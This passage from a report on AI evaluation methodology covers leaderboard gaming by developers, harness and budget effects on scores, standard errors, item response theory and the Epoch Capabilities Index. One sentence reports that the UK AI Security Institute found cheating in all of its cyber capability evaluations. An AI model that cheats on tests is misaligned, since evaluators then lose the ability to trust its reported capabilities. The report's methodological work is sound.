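The main way around the limit is to make judging easier than answering. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Software tests and formal proof checkers help for this reason. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. ChatEval, listed among earlier methods in *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has several models debate the grade.

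It is still unclear whether debate or extra checks let a judge keep up with stronger models. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges, and Fiedler cites its finding that judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. The gains from self-critique in 2026 came from reducing known biases, such as favouring long answers. A judge without that bias may still miss an error in an argument it can't follow. Judges also badly underestimated the first reasoning models when comparing transcripts from saturated tests. Evaluators can check a judge by planting known errors in strong answers and counting how many it finds.

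### Preference leaderboards and selective submission

Crowd votes avoid some of these problems because users decide what is good. On Arena's main leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names. A statistical model converts the votes to scores. A 100-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means about 51%.

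The votes measure preference directly but accuracy poorly. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites several studies in which such votes rewarded answers for seeming helpful but did little to reward them for being factually correct, honest or safe. This problem gets worse as models improve, since a voter can spot an absurd answer to a medical question but may miss a subtle mistake.

Developers can also influence the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Every score includes some luck, so the best of many scores is probably too high. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different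 versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena's operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said any developer could test multiple versions and that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades to zero as new votes arrive. They rejected a simulation in the paper that suggested much larger gains, because its result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. The simulation is weak evidence anyway, because the paper's text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

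Both sides' estimates of how much luck raises the top score are plausible, because the gain depends on the number of votes. The identical copies had error margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With independent errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would shrink this gain, so LMArena's estimate of 11 points is reasonable for a model with 3,000 votes.

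New votes remove the luck, but a developer can still pick the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that it encourages developers to game the system and hides the scores of the rejected versions. His objection seems right if people read the leaderboard as a measure of general quality, because a version chosen for its popularity with voters may be worse at other things.

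Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use for training. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps on similar prompts, but not how much it would raise a model's score on Arena itself.

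Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is the one it will release, and the score is preliminary at first. This prevents a developer from testing one model and releasing another, but not from choosing the most popular of several versions.

### Experts and their disagreements

Experts can catch errors that crowds and judges miss, but they often disagree about open-ended work. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared research ideas written by AI models, and their pairwise agreement on overall quality was only 56.8%. In a dataset examined by *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts rating the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. A single expert's verdict on an open-ended answer is therefore weak evidence of its quality, even if the same expert could reliably mark a calculation.

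Averages over many items are more stable than verdicts on single items. The model ranking in *Ideation Arena* hardly changed when the researchers dropped half of the experts at random, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. But rankings are more likely to change when they include more models. In *Whose Gold?*, switching to a different group of annotators reversed the verdict on 29.8% of items without changing a ranking of six models. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

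Expert grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models gets harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts. A new panel might grade more strictly, so the evaluator should have it regrade some old answers. Models can also produce specialised work faster than experts can check it, as the 722 AI-written mathematics papers showed.

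### Fitting a grader to a few human labels

Many developers have only a small amount of human feedback, such as a few dozen thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics turns this into an automatic grader in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and the feedback and writes candidate metrics. By default there are 17, mostly model judges that each apply one criterion or rubric.
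2. A search selects the most relevant metrics from these and a library of 48 existing ones.
3. A regression finds the weighted combination of metrics that best predicts the human ratings.
4. The software reports the weights, so that the developer can see which qualities seem to matter to users.

The regression uses partial least squares, which works even with almost as many metrics as ratings and with metrics that overlap. Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the grader ranks answers exactly as people do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

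| Task | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Code completion | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel planning | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

AutoMetrics beat the plain judge in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the gains were small. Even its best result, 0.38, means it put only about 69% of pairs in the same order as people did, ignoring ties. With GPT-4o-mini, it did no better than chance on the travel-planning dataset, which has only 72 examples. It is therefore useful for comparing early versions of a product over many answers, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is good.

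A fitted grader also misses the errors that its human raters couldn't detect. If users can't tell that a travel plan relies on a train that doesn't run, fitting the grader to their ratings won't make it reward checking the timetable. The risk is greater when developers use the grader as a training reward, as Ryan and colleagues also did. Evaluators should hold out some human labels to test the finished grader, and have an expert check those labels.

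## Running the test and stating the uncertainty

Two teams can give the same items to the same model, use the same grader and still report different scores. The usual reason is that they ran the test under different conditions, which published scores often leave out. To repeat a result, another evaluator needs at least these details:

| Condition | What to report | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
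| Model version | The exact version and the date of the run | A developer may update a model without renaming it |
| Prompt | The full text, and whether the evaluator tuned it for each model | Wording that suits one model may confuse another |
| Harness | The software, its settings and what the model can remember between steps | A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to start again |
| Tools | Code execution, web access and so on | A model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations itself |
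| Attempts | The number per item and how they count | One success in ten attempts is easier than success on the first |
| Budget | The limit on tokens or money per item, and the amount the model used | A model may run out before it finishes |
| Refusals | Whether they count as failures | See the example below |

Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 items and solves 72 of the other 90. It scores 72% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the evaluator drops them. The 72% describes what a customer would get. Both figures could underestimate a dangerous capability, because the model might have been able to solve all ten items it refused. An evaluator can reword those items or ask the developer for a version of the model without safeguards.

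Evaluators can adapt the prompt to each model, which may be necessary to find out what the model is capable of. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends always scoring answers in the same way. It also recommends recording each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Evaluators should tune prompts on items that won't be scored, since tuning on the scored ones can inflate the result.

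Evaluators should also read some transcripts of successful runs before trusting the success count, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisers tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation when it gets long.

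| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

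The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest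 the same effect.

When a harness is weak, a low score may mean that the model can't learn the game or that the tester gave it no way to remember what it had learned. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives models from different companies the same minimal interface. It now reports both the Standard and Provider Adapter scores and labels them. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer whose own software uses the same features as the adapter.

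Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

### Scores as a curve over budget

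On the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one model's score ranged from 35 to 58 depending on its effort setting. That range is almost twice the 12-point gap between the leading model and the best open one. A model's score therefore depends on the budget the evaluator chooses, so it's better to report scores at several budgets. The following invented example shows why.

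| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 30% |
| $10 | 46% | 48% |
| $100 | 48% | 66% |

If B is the successor to A, an evaluator who stops at $1 will report that the developer's models got worse, even though B is ahead by 18 points at $100. A's score has nearly levelled off, so more money probably won't help it much with this harness. B is still improving, so 66% is best read as a lower bound on its capability.

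AISI found that raising compute limits changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to move. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice to always interpret a model's cyber risk in light of the test's compute budget. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a well-funded attacker won't keep to the evaluator's limit.

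Evaluators should plot each run's actual cost, because the effort setting predicts it poorly. In ARC Prize's results, maximum effort was Astra's cheapest setting on both harnesses. Astra may have needed fewer moves when it used more reasoning on each one.

Curves are expensive to measure, but evaluators can save money by testing some parts more than others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and 10 attempts at each, described in *Knowing When to Stop*, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without changing the overall conclusions. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, because an evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as one model is significantly ahead will find too many false differences.

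### The standard error

Scores vary by chance even if every condition stays the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another. For n independent items marked right or wrong, and a score of s,

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

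95% interval = s ± 1.96 × SE

A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval of 76.5% to 83.5%.

Some of this error comes from the choice of items, and some from the model giving different answers to the same item. Repeated sampling, which averages the model's scores over several attempts at each item, reduces only the error from varying answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Two attempts per item cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the scores for each item before calculating the standard error, because five attempts at 200 items are not 1,000 independent observations.

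The right margin also depends on whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator can ignore the error from choosing the items. Under Miller's assumption, a test of 200 items would have these 95% margins:

| Claim | One attempt per item | Ten attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (these 200 items) | ±5.7 points | ±1.8 points |
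| Generalized accuracy (similar items) | ±6.9 points | ±4.4 points |

The usual formula gives ±6.9, which is too wide for a claim about the benchmark alone. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, because this changes what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly from one-third to 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more probable answer and scores 75%, although the model itself hasn't changed.

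### Related items

The simple formula assumes that items are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or generate many problems from one template. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. To account for this, the evaluator adds up each item's score minus the overall score within every group, or cluster. Calling these totals D₁, D₂ and so on,

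clustered SE = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_C²) / n

for C clusters. Miller compared the two formulas using real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by drawing many tests of 100 school maths problems from a large pool. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when each test had 10 problems from each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the pool's true score only 51% of the time.

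A standard formula gives the size of the penalty for m items per source:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for the templates, so with 10 problems per template the design effect is about 7.7. The 100 problems therefore provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Clustered formulas become unreliable with only a few clusters, because so few provide little information about how much clusters vary. In the 10-template case, resampling whole templates still gave intervals that were too narrow, with 85% coverage. Qiu had more success estimating ρ from separate results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to at least 93% for single-attempt scores, but it didn't work well for success within 16 attempts.

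The templates experiment used one small model, and ρ varies a lot between tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, ρ was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu predicted this loss of precision fairly accurately from 10 earlier submissions, so a team can often use public results to plan a test.

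### Comparing two models

Suppose Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 83% on the same 500 items. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

which is 2.5 points, for a 95% margin of ±4.8. The difference of 3 points could easily be chance. This calculation ignores the fact that both models found many of the same items easy or hard. A paired comparison looks at the results item by item:

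| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 385 | 15 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The models got the same result on 455 items, and B won 30 of the 45 on which they differed. The correlation r between their item scores is about 0.7, and

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

reduces the margin to ±2.6 points. B's lead is now statistically significant, with an interval of about 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the evaluator hasn't run a single extra item.

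The gain depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be ±3.4 points and the comparison would remain unresolved. Readers can't calculate the correlation or the margin from two overall scores, so evaluators should publish results for each item or at least the paired standard error. When items come in clusters, evaluators can apply the clustered formula to the differences.

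### How many items a comparison needs

For an unpaired comparison, the number of items per model at which the 95% margin equals the gap d between the scores is

n = 1.96² × [s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)] / d²

Distinguishing a model that scores 97% from one that scores 98% takes about 1,900 items per model. A one-point gap in the middle of the scale takes more, about 19,000 items per model for 50% and 51%. But scores near the ceiling have less room to differ, so the same proportional reduction in failures takes more items to detect there. Going from 97% to 98% removes a third of the failures, as does going from 70% to 80%, which takes only about 140 items per model to detect.

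With 1,900 items, there is only about a 50% chance of detecting a true one-point gap, because the observed gap will be smaller than the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance, Miller's formula replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which doubles the requirement to about 3,800 items.

Miller also estimates that a paired comparison needs 969 items to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models' success probabilities. The stated assumptions (evenly spread probabilities with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, and correcting this reduces the answer to 727. The calculation also leaves out the noise in individual answers. Including it raises the number to about 3,600 with one attempt per item, or just over 1,000 with ten. Miller's target is therefore reasonable if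 evaluators can run about ten attempts per item.

### Small tests

Many of the hardest tests have far fewer than 1,000 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn against using the standard margin-of-error formula on them. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. In simulated tests with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every item correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain.

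Astra scored 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4. The standard formula gives a confidence interval of 93% to 102%, which extends past the maximum possible score of 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 87% to 99.6%.

A simple Bayesian method gives nearly the same answer. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results:

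accuracy ~ Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong)

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 87% to 99% for Astra. The method also prevents overconfidence when a type of failure never appears in the test, since 0 failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another. In the 500-item example, the probability that B is better is about 89% if the analysis ignores the pairing and about 99% if it uses the pairing. In simulations with small, clustered tests, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters reached the intended coverage throughout. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the methods assumed. But in checks with other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than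 that of the standard formula.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a test size at which the standard formula becomes safe. The Wilson interval and the simple Bayesian method take one or two lines of code and work for large tests too, so evaluators have little reason not to use them by default.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers setting objectives, running evaluations and reporting results. A month later, NIST published AI 800-3, a statistical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are reporting, and it demonstrates generalized linear mixed models. Like item response theory, these models estimate ability and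 difficulty together. They often give narrower intervals, but they require stronger assumptions.

Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In a NIST example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and the other about logical arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, so repeating the logic questions would be the better use of extra attempts.

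AISI has mostly released tools, including optstop and HiBayES. HiBayES is a Bayesian framework for evaluations with a hierarchical structure, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The UK and US both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance recommends power analysis, the calculation of how many items a comparison needs. The guidance focuses on existing automated tests of capability and does not cover how to interpret results or the problems specific to testing agents.

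NIST's guidelines are voluntary, and Keller, Steed and Bergman list the best way to report evaluation results among the field's open questions.

### The minimum to ask of a reported score

A reader should be able to find enough information to write a description like this invented one:

> Model B (version of 1 September 2026) solved 415 of 500 items with one attempt at each (83.0%, 95% interval 79.5% to 86.0%). No two items share a source. The harness and prompts are public. The harness allowed code execution and up to $5 per item, and the average cost was $1.90. The model refused four items, which count as failures. Model A solved 400 of the same items under the same conditions, a paired difference of 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.6). With a limit of $50 per item, Model B scored 85.2%.

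If only the interval is missing, the reader can calculate a rough one from the score and the number of independent items. A missing harness or budget is more serious because the reader can't calculate it. If either is missing, the reader shouldn't rank the score against results from elsewhere or take a low score as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

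## Placing different models and tests on one ability scale

Raw percentages from different tests can't be joined into a single series, as GPT-6 Astra's two FrontierMath scores showed. Developers usually stop running a benchmark once it saturates, so a chart of AI progress over several years has to switch from one benchmark to another. If the chart joins the raw percentages, it will show a sharp fall at each switch to a harder test.

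An evaluator can link two tests if some models have taken both. In this invented example, only Model B has:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | Not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 20% |
| Model C | Not tested | 40% |

B's odds of success are 9 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 4 on the new one, so the new test lowers its odds by a factor of 36. If that factor is the same for every model, C's odds of 2 to 3 on the new test imply odds of 24 to 1 on the old one, or a score of 96%. Under the same assumption, A's 80% on the old test implies a score of about 10% on the new one. C is therefore the strongest of the three, even though its 40% on the new test looks much worse than A's 80%.

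This estimate depends heavily on B. If B had memorised some of the old test's questions and would otherwise have scored 80% on it, the factor would be 16 and C's estimated score on the old test would fall to 91%. If dozens of models had taken both tests, one inflated score would distort the estimate much less. Shared questions can also link two tests. If both tests include the same 20 questions, the evaluator can use the results on those questions to compare the two groups of models, and then estimate how hard the other questions are.

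### The two-parameter model

Item response theory applies this idea to individual items. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and its two-parameter version gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. Software estimates all three from a table of which models solved which items. A one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter version adds a minimum success rate for guessing.

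The usefulness of an item for measuring a particular model is called its information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose three items each have a = 1.5, with difficulties of −1, 1 and 3. A weaker model has an ability of 0 and a stronger one has an ability of 2.

| | Easy item (b = −1) | Middle item (b = 1) | Hard item (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, weaker model | 81.8% | 18.2% | 1.1% |
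| Success rate, stronger model | 98.9% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Information, weaker model | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.024 |
| Information, stronger model | 0.024 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The easy item provides about one-fourteenth as much information about the stronger model as the middle item does. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce this error to 0.3 for the stronger model, an evaluator would need about 33 items like the middle one or about 450 like the easy one. A saturated test, whose items are mostly easy for a strong model, therefore needs many more items to measure that model with the same precision.

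Adaptive testing uses the same formula to choose items one at a time. The software gives the model an item, updates its estimate of the model's θ, and then picks the remaining item with the most information at that estimate. A model that keeps answering correctly gets harder items, and the test stops once the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Two models can therefore answer almost entirely different questions and still get scores on the same scale.

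### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used nearly the same equation for whole benchmarks. The model's expected score on a benchmark replaces the chance of success on an item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, scores rise gradually with capability, so the slope is shallow.

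The data came partly from Epoch AI's own tests and partly from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. Dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about 19% of the possible combinations, but enough models shared benchmarks to place them all on one scale. The researchers fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values.

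Any fit of this kind leaves the scale undetermined. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The equation does not include release dates or training compute, so the steady rise comes from the test scores alone.

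The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The index's benchmarks cover coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models used in academic research. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fitting method is now Bayesian and produces an uncertainty interval for every model except those two. Their scores are fixed by definition, so each interval describes a model's position relative to them.

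On this scale, 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before. It scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra scores that model at 167. This is a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, close to the rate of 15 points a year.

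### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a score of 167 means nothing by itself, because the scale's two reference values are arbitrary. The scale also has no maximum. Differences between scores are meaningful, because within the statistical model a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The same gain on the index can change benchmark scores by very different amounts. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are about 0.84 units on the original scale. If Claude scores 50% on a benchmark, GPT-5 should score about 70% if the benchmark's slope is 1 and about 97% if it is 4. Economic value doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the index either. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

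The largest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true and made the assumption for simplicity. The single number still predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on the image-based test GeoBench, where Gemini models did better than predicted. An index that averages over coding and image tests could mislead a customer who needs a coding model.

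Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by re-estimating each model's capability within a domain while keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. A model can then be rated strong in one subject and weak in another, but the method still assumes that one number is enough to describe its capability within each subject.

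The index is probably least certain for the strongest models. If a model scores 99% on most of the benchmarks, its position depends mainly on the few where it scores lower. Those are often the newest, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. If so, the first model to do well on a new benchmark may be rated too high at first, and its score could fall as more results arrive, even though the model hasn't changed.

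### Whether the scale mostly measures model size

A scale can predict scores well without measuring a distinct ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that the capabilities two popular methods identify are often just model size.

One of these methods is factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence. It assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together:

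score on a test = sum of (loading × factor) + error

A test's loading on a factor is how strongly that factor affects the test. Kearns discusses a study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, in which an "Artificial General Ability" factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. In an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Psychologists have no reason to control for parameter count, because people don't have one.

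Observational scaling laws, introduced by Ruan and colleagues in 2024, also compress many scores into a few numbers. They use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Within a family of models, each of these numbers rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. An S-shaped curve then converts the numbers into a predicted score on a new task. Researchers can fit the method to public models without training any themselves. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast the scores of stronger ones more accurately than compute alone did. Kearns objects that the method has no term for measurement error, so an oddity in the wording of one benchmark's questions can affect the capability estimates. The first component alone explained about 80% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data, and Kearns suspects that it too is a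 proxy for model size.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

capability = w × ln(number of parameters) + residual

transformed test score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

The residual represents differences in capability between models of the same size, and the error term represents the quirks of each test. The transformation accounts for guessing and for scores that level off near 0% and 100%. Kearns fitted this statistical model to 4,395 language models on Hugging Face's OpenLLM Leaderboard, using 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of the BIG-Bench collection.

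Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. One covers simple counting and parsing, another sarcasm and everyday causal reasoning, and the third tasks that mostly the largest models can do, such as tracking shuffled objects.

However, the change seems to come from the transformation rather than from including size. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without size, and its factors explained almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). Parameter count still accounted for 38% to 55% of the variation in each of the structured model's three main factors. The structured model scored better on two indices that penalise unnecessary complexity, but the version without size fitted better on the other measures.

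Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time. He estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted them to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model's lead over the observational law wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. His significance test didn't pair the two methods' errors by subtask, but a paired test on the published errors still finds no significant difference (p of about 0.18).

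These results support a weaker version of the critique. Size clearly affects the factors, but it explained only about 47% of the dominant one in the ordinary analysis. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that are good at one subtask tend to be good at others for reasons besides their parameter count. Training data and methods are obvious candidates. The ECI's single score can therefore still be a useful summary of performance, but it isn't evidence that models have a general intelligence like the one psychologists describe in people.

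### Scaling laws for ability

Developers can also use an ability scale to forecast a large model's performance from small ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, proceed in four steps:

1. They estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from models that have already answered it.
2. They estimate the ability of each new small model with an adaptive test of 50 questions per benchmark.
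3. They fit ability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute and extend the line to the larger model.
4. They put the predicted ability into the item response equation for every question and average the results.

The researchers also replace right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which changes more smoothly. In simulations of the one-parameter model, two test-takers were enough to recover the question difficulties from probabilities, whereas right-or-wrong scores required at least 64. This is a best case, because the simulated probabilities contained very little noise and came from the same equation the researchers were fitting.

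The main experiment used 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on the 25 datasets that Heineman and colleagues studied. The models had answered 37,682 questions from 10 benchmarks. Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on five datasets, then tried to predict how the other 20 would rank at 1 billion parameters. Their method predicted the ranking more reliably than the alternatives on four benchmarks, including PIQA and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU and two sets of science questions, it only matched an ordinary scaling law based on the probability of the correct answer.

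It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose questions are too similar in difficulty for item selection to help much. The standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on the harder set of science questions.

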